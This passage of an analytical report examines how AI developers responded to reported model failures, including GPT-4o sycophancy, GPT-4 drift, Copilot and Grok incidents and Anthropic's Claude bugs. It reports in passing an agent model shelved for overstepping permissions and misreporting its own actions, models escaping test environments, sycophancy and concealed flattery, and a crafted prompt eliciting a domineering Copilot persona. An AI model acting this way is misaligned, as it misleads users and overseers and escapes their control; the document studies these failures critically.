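The launch-blocking rule could explain the decision. Deception is one of the faults OpenAI named in May 2025, and users might well prefer a less lazy model in an A/B test. If GPT-6.1 Astra did well in one, OpenAI overruled good results, which it had failed to do with HH. But Pearl mentions no A/B test and gives no scores, so we can't tell whether the results were good or bad.

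OpenAI's newer security rules explain its decision to shelve the model at least as well. After the Hugging Face security incident of summer 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls and began requiring models of the Astra class to go through "blocking alignment evaluations" before its staff could use them widely as coding agents. Those rules are meant to stop this kind of model, one that oversteps its permissions, so OpenAI might have shelved it even without the GPT-4o sycophancy failure.

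OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so its customers already had a model less than a month old, and an agent that misreports its own actions could drive some of them away. Releasing it would also have brought bad publicity, because stories about models escaping from their test environments had been in the news for months. Pearl thinks OpenAI had a faulty product and, to its credit, didn't ship it.

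All of these could be true at once, but the security rules probably mattered most, because asking permission is much more important for a model that acts on someone's computer than for one that only talks. The shelving shows that OpenAI will cancel a release over how a model behaves, but not that it would do so if the model scored well and the only warning sign was its testers' unease.

### Volunteers and spot checks

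OpenAI said it planned an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases". A single trial with volunteers would be enough to keep that promise, even if many other releases went without one. To judge how seriously OpenAI took the idea, an outsider would need a list of releases showing which ones volunteers had tried before launch.

OpenAI's promise to give spot checks more weight is just as hard to verify, because the company weighs them internally. OpenAI defends its decisions with scores and online trials in the safety sections of the GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 cards. It doesn't report what its model designers thought of the new models' tone.

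The GPT-5 card does include one example of human judgment. GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test of sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the offending answers and judged them low in severity, and the company released the model with a promise to improve. That may have been the right decision, but the review made the launch easier, and the lesson of HH was that hands-on review should sometimes count against a launch.

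### How sycophantic are the later models?

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training as well as the tests. It took conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. The gushing answer to the weak essay might still score highest on user approval, but it would now lose points for sycophancy. This change also fulfilled OpenAI's promise in the first postmortem to refine its training techniques.

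OpenAI then measured the results offline and online. The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw a bad response. For the online measurement, OpenAI randomly sampled the model's replies during early A/B tests and estimated how common sycophancy was.

| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Online sycophancy compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
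| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 | Baseline |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | Not reported |

The online measurement was the more important advance because it let A/B tests measure sycophancy directly. A model like HH could still win on thumbs-up ratings, but the same test would show that it flattered people more.

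The numbers are hard to interpret, though. OpenAI doesn't explain the offline scale, so 0.145 could mean that 14.5% of the answers were sycophantic, or that 0.145 was the average of how bad they were. It also doesn't give the size of either sample or a margin of error. A 69% fall could be from 10 sycophantic answers in 100 to about three, or from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,000, and OpenAI doesn't say which is closer to the truth. The baseline is also the most recent GPT-4o rather than HH, so the scores don't measure how bad the April update was.

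The offline score has a deeper problem if the same grader produced both the training reward and the test result, because GPT-5 would then have been trained to satisfy the grader that tested it. OpenAI doesn't rule this out. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical review of the card on the forum LessWrong, accepts that making obnoxious flattery subtler is a large improvement in the short term. But it warns that training against one fault may teach a model to hide it, which would be more dangerous. Adler told Goldman much the same in the spring.

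Independent tests suggest the improvement was real. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, researchers wrote 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience, and another language model, Kimi K2, continued each conversation as the user. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns. Two people then checked every reply for four bad behaviors, including sycophancy and harmful advice, and four good ones, such as pushing back, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

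In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behavior as GPT-4o but only slightly more good behavior, so it encouraged delusions much less but hardly challenged them more. The gap between the models was even wider through the API, so a company or researcher who tests only there could overestimate how much ChatGPT has improved.

The audit covered just 14 conversations per model in each interface, and its two graders agreed only moderately. It used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so it provides little evidence about memory, which OpenAI thinks sometimes makes sycophancy worse. The rubric also defines sycophancy mainly as overt praise, so these graders too could have missed it if GPT-5 had learned to flatter people more subtly, a concern raised in the LessWrong review.

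### Where did the score go?

The 2026 cards make it harder to track sycophancy. The GPT-5.5 Instant card and the August GPT-5.6 card have no sycophancy section, and OpenAI reports no sycophancy score in the safety, health or alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI may still run the test privately. If so, it could show that ChatGPT hadn't regressed by adding a sentence and a score to each card.

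The closest published measure is emotional reliance, which checks whether a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes its first evaluation set for this, created in October 2025. By 2026 OpenAI was also testing emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1%, compared with 98.9% for the version it replaced. OpenAI didn't count this as a significant decline, and it says GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but testing for it can't replace testing for sycophancy, because a model could urge users to spend more time with their friends and still tell them that a bad business idea is brilliant.

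Even the scores OpenAI publishes are difficult to compare over time. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% in its own card in May and 83.9% in the August card. OpenAI warns readers against comparing cards because it keeps changing its tests and graders. Changing the tests is sensible when the old ones have become too easy, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the comparisons OpenAI chooses to publish.

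The tests have improved. Simulated conversations can reveal faults that emerge only after many turns, which matters because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long chats. Before releasing a model, OpenAI now also tries to predict how often it will break the company's content rules. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated this from conversations resembling real traffic. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it admits that such estimates are imperfect, because traffic changes and test conditions never quite match real ones. But it also reports that in earlier research it could predict whether rates would rise very sharply. Such a forecast might have caught HH if it had covered flattery.

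### Does OpenAI still train on thumbs ratings?

OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and it isn't clear whether the company still uses them. It does still learn from what users prefer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT used a router, a program that picks the model that answers each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and how often the answers are correct.

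A router can't make a model more flattering, but it could learn to send people to a more flattering model more often if they prefer its answers. This risk was probably small when GPT-5 came out, because its two main models had similar sycophancy scores and the router was also trained on whether answers were correct. The risk would grow if OpenAI added a warmer model that people liked more.

OpenAI has also found a safer use for complaints. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors in earlier models' answers, and measured how often the new model made errors in the same situations. A grader can check a flagged error, unlike a bare thumbs-down.

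### Testing against the Model Spec

OpenAI now publishes tests of some parts of the Model Spec. In the August 2026 card, it introduced scores for how well its models follow the principles for users under 18. The tests include difficult cases involving eating disorders, an obvious thing to measure after a model had written affirmations praising hunger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8% on these cases, compared with 63.5% for the previous version, although OpenAI says none of the differences were statistically significant.

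For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it taught the model the Model Spec through many worked examples of how the principles apply. It also tested the model's honesty about its own work. One test asks a question that would normally need a web search, gives the model no search tool, and checks whether the answer admits this. GPT-6 Astra failed to admit it one-tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

These tests cover important rules. But Adler wanted one for every goal, and the 2026 scores leave out the rule that GPT-4o broke.

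### Notice of updates, and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI has been fairly good at explaining its models' known limitations. It published GPT-5.6 Sol's worse self-harm result in the model's system card. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it admits that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and it dates its later corrections. But people using HH got a release note about a more intuitive personality.

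OpenAI's timing has been less reliable. On 3 October 2025 it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It published the addendum with the safety evaluations on 27 October, more than three weeks later.

OpenAI also began switching some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It had announced the plan on 2 September, and Turley confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Someone could start an emotional conversation with GPT-4o and finish it with GPT-5. Routing a person in crisis to a safer model is easy to defend, but it meant that users couldn't rely on getting the model they had selected.

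In GPT-4o's final months, OpenAI had to decide whether to put the model's measured behavior ahead of users' affection for it, a harder test than giving notice. On 7 August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested loudly, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It later acknowledged that some of them had needed more time to adapt and preferred the older model's conversational style. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study of 668,000 Reddit posts about chatbots, describes a backlash against a forced change and a recovery around the release of GPT-5.1.

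So OpenAI had brought back a model because people liked it, even though it had just scored that model as nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. There's a reasonable case for doing so, since some users depended on GPT-4o for work or comfort, and losing it overnight could hurt them too. Making it an option for subscribers also exposed far fewer people than keeping it as the default. But the people who sought it out were probably the ones most attached to its warmth, and so perhaps the most vulnerable to its flattery. OpenAI could have shown each model's sycophancy score in the menu, so that subscribers at least knew what they were choosing.

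The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that Altman promised in October 2025 to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would retire the model, and did so about two weeks later, on 13 February. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that demanded Altman's retirement instead of the model's.

OpenAI's official reason for retiring GPT-4o was declining use: only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day. That figure is less meaningful than it sounds, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, and The Decoder notes that 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The Journal's sources had also cited the model's potential for harm. Altman had been more candid in October, when he told users that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

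## How have developers rebutted or reframed other reports?

In October 2025 Altman said that GPT-4o had been causing some users harm. A month later OpenAI's lawyers told a California court that ChatGPT had not caused a 16-year-old's death, arguing that he had misused it. OpenAI's rivals have also acknowledged faults in one place and contested them in another. Some of their denials were at least partly right. Others might have been, but the developer did not release the evidence.

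### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

By early July 2023, ChatGPT users had been complaining for weeks that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, replied on Twitter on 13 July that "we haven't made GPT-4 dumber" and that each new version was smarter than the last. He guessed that people notice more faults when they use a model heavily. He asked for examples, promised that OpenAI would look into them, and said that one of them was a bug, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*.

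At that point users had mostly offered impressions. A few days later, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, published measurements in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, which Futurism quoted, accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

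The second figure should have made readers suspicious. These were yes-or-no questions, so a model guessing at random would score about 50%. To score 2.4%, a model has to give the wrong answer almost every time.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor traced GPT-4's apparent drop in accuracy at identifying primes to the test, which used only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so GPT-4 had only replaced one bad guess with another. The drop in coding had a similar explanation. Chen and colleagues checked only whether an answer would run exactly as given, so the June version failed when it put extra text around correct code.

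Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But they drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model could score about 84% with very little arithmetic by spotting those and calling every other number prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with small factors for this reason. The matching score doesn't prove that the March version took this shortcut, and Chen and colleagues judged its reasoning mostly sound in the eight answers they read by hand.

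GPT-4's behavior had changed, though. When asked to think step by step about a number, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just its verdict. In another task, counting numbers with a certain property, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between the two versions. Chance can't explain that change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites figures from the same study showing that a single version, asked the same question twice, gave different answers only 2.8% to 7.0% of the time.

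Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities, which come from expensive pre-training, and its behavior, which developers change cheaply and often. In their view, Chen and colleagues had shown a change in behavior but not a loss of capability. On that reading, Welinder's denial is consistent with the evidence, since nobody had shown that GPT-4 was dumber.

His guess about why people were complaining is less convincing. If a company's software automatically runs the code GPT-4 writes, and GPT-4 starts wrapping that code in extra text, the software breaks. That is a new problem, not an old fault the owner has only just noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is little comfort to a frustrated user that the model still has the ability.

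OpenAI then softened its position. DailyAI reports that a week after Welinder's post, the company addressed the complaints in a short blog post about the June version, conceding that performance on some tasks might have got worse even though most of its metrics had improved. The evidence supported this better than the claim that the model had become either "dumber" or "smarter". James Zou, who co-wrote the study, was also cautious, telling Scientific American for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving.

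In 2023, OpenAI also offered developers both versions of GPT-4 as dated snapshots, so Chen and colleagues could test the critics' complaint, and Narayanan and Kapoor could check that test. OpenAI didn't give its critics the same access in 2025, so nobody outside the company can run such tests on HH and GG.

### When is the user to blame?

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of people try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Some got long, personal and odd replies in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, an early code name for the product. After a week Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone.

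Microsoft suggested two causes: a long chat can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes copies the user's tone. The company added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it.

Microsoft's response partly acknowledges the problem and partly reframes it. The word "provoked" puts part of the blame on the user, and Microsoft never describes what Bing wrote, so a reader who had missed the news might think the chatbot had only repeated itself. Microsoft also reported that 71% of the ratings on Bing's answers were thumbs-up. That figure is less reassuring now than in 2023, given how much users liked HH.

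Still, the explanation was sensible, and Microsoft acted on it. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* soon announced a cap of five chat turns per session and 50 per day. Five turns is a third of the length at which Microsoft had said problems began, so it was either being careful or had doubts about its own figure. OpenAI's later admission that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations makes the link with length more believable. The second cause, copying the user's tone, is closely related to sycophancy.

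In February 2024, people found that a single message could make Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, tell them they had to worship it, so the length of the conversation couldn't explain the behavior. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate 'god-like' persona* reproduces the message, in which the user complains about Copilot's new name, "SupremacyAGI", and about being legally required to worship it. Microsoft called the replies "an exploit, not a feature" in a statement to Futurism that The Daily Dot repeated.

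Microsoft's answer was fair for that message. The user supplied the name, the law and the worship, and Copilot elaborated on them. Copilot should have declined, but we can't infer much from the exchange about how it would respond to someone asking for a recipe.

Microsoft then gave the same explanation for replies that didn't fit it well. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) quotes a spokesperson who said the behavior was limited to "a small number of prompts that were intentionally crafted" to get past the safety systems, and that people using Copilot as intended wouldn't experience it. But Colin Fraser, a data scientist, had asked Copilot whether he should end it all. It first told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he didn't. Fraser denied using any trick. Another user told Copilot that they had PTSD and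 that emojis would cause them extreme pain. Copilot kept using emojis and said it didn't care whether they lived or died.

Both messages may have been tests, and the one about emojis certainly reads like one, but testing a chatbot isn't the same as exploiting it. An exploit disguises a request to get past a safeguard, as when someone who wants bomb-making instructions asks for a story about a chemist. Asking a chatbot whether to end it all involves no disguise, and handling that question safely is part of the service "as intended". Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters, but it published neither the prompts nor a count of them, so nobody can verify the "small number".

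OpenAI used a legal version of the same argument in the Raine case. In its November 2025 answer to the parents' complaint, it argued that any harm Adam Raine suffered was caused at least partly by his "misuse" of ChatGPT, including unauthorized or unforeseeable use. It pointed to its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited bypassing safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

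This is reframing, because OpenAI accepts that the conversations took place but disputes what they mean. Some allowance is due because a defendant that fails to raise a defense early may lose the right to use it, so lawyers tend to raise every one they can. OpenAI's engineers might not describe what happened as "misuse." The 100 referrals also suggest that a safeguard was working much of the time.

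But "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other statements. OpenAI said it was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide, so it had foreseen that people might ask them. Three months before the filing, it had also admitted that its chatbot could give many good answers and then a dangerous one late in a long exchange. The terms of use may help OpenAI in court, but they are a poor safety measure because a rule about parental consent doesn't prevent a 16-year-old from using the chatbot.

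OpenAI submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal. This protects the family's privacy and still lets someone outside the company check its account of events, which is more than Microsoft offered.

### Which of Google's screenshots were fake?

In May 2024 Google began putting AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results for everyone in the United States. Within about a week, people were sharing screenshots of overviews that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. Quartz also describes a widely shared overview that encouraged a depressed user toward suicide.

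Google's *AI Overviews: About last week*, published on 30 May, contains both a good explanation and a rebuttal. Google admits that some odd and inaccurate overviews "certainly did show up". Almost nobody had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, but a geological software company's website had republished satire on the subject, which the system drew on. The suggestion to use glue came from a discussion forum. Google says it made more than a dozen technical changes, such as limiting the use of satire and user-generated content and showing no overview for some kinds of query.

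Google also says that a "very large number" of the screenshots were fakes. It says Overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression "never appeared", and it encourages anyone who sees such a screenshot to check by running the search.

Google's denial may well be true. Anyone can fake a search result in a couple of minutes, and Google has records of what it showed. But the check Google proposes can't settle the matter. Google had just changed which searches produce an overview, so a search on 30 May wouldn't show what someone saw a week earlier. Even without that change, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that identical searches can produce different overviews seconds apart. Google could instead have listed the disputed searches and said what it had displayed for each, according to its logs.

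Google also played down the errors it admitted. It said that practically no one had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and it pointed readers to Google Trends, its public record of search interest, to confirm this. This is useful evidence that outsiders can check. But Google also says it gets many novel searches, so a fault that affects only unusual questions can still affect many people.

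Google's most impressive figure is that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview produced a content policy violation. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material, so an overview that gives the wrong opening year for a museum wouldn't count. Google said only that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature, and gave no accuracy figure for either.

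At the request of The New York Times, an AI startup called Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. But the share of correct answers whose linked pages didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

Google objected to the study's method. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study "has serious holes", according to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Google said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi isn't a safety organization, but any outside tester can expect this kind of objection.

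The objection is partly right. SimpleQA's makers kept questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the test is harder than ordinary searching. Errors in its answer key could also make Google look worse than it is. The objection most weakens the same report's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles about 570 million searches an hour, or 5 trillion a year, and 9% of the hourly figure is about 51 million. But this calculation assumes that every search gets an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

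The objection barely weakens the finding about sources. Oumi used the same test in both rounds, so an unrepresentative set of questions can't easily explain why the links got worse. The newly correct answers can't easily explain it either, because correct answers with full support fell from about 54% of all searches in the first round (63% of 85%) to about 40% in the second (44% of 91%). A better reply would have questioned the grading, since Oumi used its own AI model to judge the answers and that model makes mistakes too.

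Google wrote in 2024 that it built AI Overviews to show only information backed up by top web results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims in the overviews. This needn't conflict with Oumi's figure of 56%, because an overview usually makes several claims. If every overview made seven, each with an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 56% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The match is partly luck, as the two studies used different searches. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

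### Why did xAI's story keep changing?

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that users of the social network X can ask to reply to posts. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters for more than a day. xAI then said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May.

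Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said the change to Grok's prompt had "circumvented" its review process and promised new checks on employees who edit the prompt. xAI also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Outsiders could check this more easily than most of OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o failure.

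But by calling the change "unauthorized", xAI shifts the blame away from itself, even though whoever made the change must have had access to the prompt. The statement, as Gizmodo quotes it, describes the subject only as "a political topic" and doesn't name the person responsible or give a motive. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation for another incident in February. If people bypassed the review process twice in three months, the main fault was probably in the process.

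The July failure was worse. For 16 hours on 7 and 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 9 July, Musk first attributed this to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". That is true of many failures, including GPT-4o's, but it doesn't explain why Grok had suddenly become so compliant.

A few days later the Grok team apologized for the chatbot's "horrific behavior". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the team said that an update had accidentally restored old instructions, and that it had removed the code and would publish the new prompt. In a post from the Grok account, reproduced by Willison (2025), the company said it had run ablations, which OpenAI did not report for GPT-4o, and had identified three lines that led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. One told Grok to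 understand the tone of a post and "Reflect that in your response", and another told it to "keep it engaging".

The first of those lines closely resembles the instruction to match the user's "vibe" in ChatGPT's old system prompt, which many people wrongly blamed in April. But xAI had tested its suspicion before announcing it. It didn't publish the results, but it named the exact words, so someone with access to the model could restore them and check the effect. xAI identified a cause more specifically than OpenAI did in its postmortems, though a prompt is also much easier to test than a mixture of reward signals.

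Musk then complicated this explanation in a 12 July post, quoted by Maginative, in which he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both accounts could be true, because an instruction to copy the tone of a thread produces praise of Hitler only if the model is already prone to writing it when prompted. In that case, the model would still be prone to writing it after the three lines were deleted.

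By January 2026, xAI was no longer candid. Since late December, users had been asking Grok to alter photos of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok's account had posted the results publicly. When Gizmodo asked xAI for comment, the company replied, "Legacy Media Lies." Grok wrote an apology for an image of two young girls, but only because a user asked it to. A chatbot can write an apology for almost anything on request, and doing so doesn't commit anyone at the company to act.

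The evidence against xAI was strong. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times used two AI models to sort 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the full set showed sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that just over 3 million showed sexualized men, women or children.

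xAI could have raised fair questions about method. CCDH counted swimwear as sexual, so its total is sensitive to the definition. Its figure of 23,000 sexualized images of children comes from finding 101 in a random sample of 20,000, and sampling error alone makes anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, turns the estimate into "at least" 23,000, which is too confident. But no such correction would have rescued the claim that the press was lying. Musk had fought CCDH before, in a 2023 lawsuit claiming that it broke the law when it gathered data showing a rise in hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and in January 2026 an appeal was pending. A complaint about how someone obtained the data doesn't show that their result is wrong.

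Musk also shifted attention to the users. Semafor's *AI chatbot Grok under fire for sexual images* (2026) reports his warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it. People who request such images deserve much of the blame, but xAI's system made the pictures from the photo and sentence they supplied, and then published them.

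Meanwhile the company was trying to fix the problem, though it wouldn't discuss it. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and on 14 January it said it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards, and that Grok's own app and website had no such limits. Reuters found that Grok would still sexualize pictures of people when told they hadn't consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

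Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January. By mid-October it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. The European Commission was also investigating.

### When is a rebuttal the right response?

A developer should deny a false report. It should also object when the evidence is real but doesn't support the conclusion, as with the prime numbers. A company that apologized for every viral screenshot would mislead people about its product and reward whoever made the fake ones.

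A developer that denies a user's report should carry more of the burden of proof, because it has the logs, the old versions and the ability to run the same prompt thousands of times. A user who shares the full conversation, the date and the name of the model has usually given everything they have. If the developer hasn't looked yet, it should say that it is investigating. Welinder's request for examples was a reasonable start.

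If the developer says a screenshot is fake, it should say which one and what its records show for that request. If it blames an exploit, it should show that ordinary requests don't produce the same behavior. Microsoft could have put Fraser's question to Copilot 1,000 times in new chats and published the number of bad replies, which would have been far more informative than "a small number of prompts". Even zero failures in 1,000 tries would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 bad replies if a million people asked that question.

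Anyone who objects to a report's method should offer a better measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime, then ran the missing half with numbers that weren't and explained how they chose them. OpenAI could have done the same in an afternoon. Google could have had people grade a sample of real searches and published the error rate.

Some evidence shouldn't be public, such as a working exploit that can help copycats until the developer fixes it, or a dead teenager's conversations, which belong first to his family. In those cases the developer can show the material to a court, a regulator or an independent tester, and tell the public who has seen it.

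A rebuttal should also concede whatever is true in the criticism. OpenAI could have said in its first reply that GPT-4 now behaved differently and that some people's prompts might stop working. Its customers would have found that more useful than the claim that the model was smarter.

The table applies the eight tests to each response. The tests are designed for cases where something went wrong, so a company that correctly denied a false report would fail most of them despite having done nothing wrong. The low marks count against Microsoft's Copilot statement and xAI's January 2026 statement because the reports were largely true. OpenAI's 2023 reply gets partial credit on the last test for the dated snapshots, and its court answer gets the same for the sealed transcripts. xAI's July 2025 statement does better than OpenAI's GPT-4o postmortem on outside verification and worse on explaining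 why its checks failed.

| Response | Confirms behavior | Accepts responsibility | Explains cause | Explains failed checks and who decided | Corrects fault | Checkable promises | States harm and reach | Lets outsiders verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, 2 May 2025 (acknowledgment) | Yes | Yes | Yes, provisionally | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI on GPT-4, 2023 (rebuttal, later softened) | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
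| Microsoft on Bing, 2023 (partial acknowledgment and reframing) | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Microsoft on Copilot, 2024 (reframing) | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Google on AI Overviews, 2024 (acknowledgment mixed with rebuttal) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Google on Oumi's study, 2026 (rebuttal on method) | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
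| xAI on Grok, May 2025 (reframing) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| xAI on Grok, July 2025 (acknowledgment) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| xAI and X on Grok, January 2026 (rebuttal and reframing) | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI in the Raine case, November 2025 (reframing) | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |

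## Have later incident reports been as candid?

Some later accounts explain the technical cause better than OpenAI's GPT-4o postmortem did, and in one case the developer let outsiders examine the evidence. But OpenAI published its long post on GPT-4o eight days after the rollout began, while the comparable accounts below took six to seven weeks.

### Anthropic's three bugs

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent. On 17 September it published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), in which it blamed three bugs in the systems that run the model.

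One bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. A second bug put stray characters into answers, so a reply to a question in English might contain a Thai word. The third, in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips, could make Claude overlook the most likely next word.

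Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, told users on 12 September that the company had found the causes, had deployed a fix for each and saw no ongoing issues. It promised a technical postmortem the following week, which Anthropic delivered. The notice was a little optimistic, because the postmortem shows that the fix for the misdirected requests didn't reach everyone on Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

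Anthropic accepts responsibility plainly ("we didn't meet that bar") and explains why its checks missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the company's tests didn't detect the decline that users noticed. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

Anthropic's report is better than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o in two respects. It gives figures for exposure, including that about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. It also includes code that reproduces the compiler bug, which Anthropic had shared with the compiler's engineers, so people outside the company could confirm one of the three causes.

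But a bug is much easier to admit to than a decision. Nobody at Anthropic chose to put Thai words into English answers, whereas OpenAI had to say that it overruled its own testers because users liked the model. OpenAI's admission was harder to make, though less evidence supported it.

Anthropic also wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The bugs explain the complaints well enough without another cause, but outsiders can't verify that Anthropic never reduces quality for these reasons.

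### What Anthropic told Claude Code users

In spring 2026 programmers complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic responded on 23 April with *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again identified three causes, though this time one was a deliberate choice.

On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It made the change because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. In the company's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster for most tasks. Anthropic explained the change to users in a dialog box.

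When people complained, Anthropic first added startup notices and a selector to show them that they could change the setting, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, and in the April post it called lowering the default "the wrong tradeoff".

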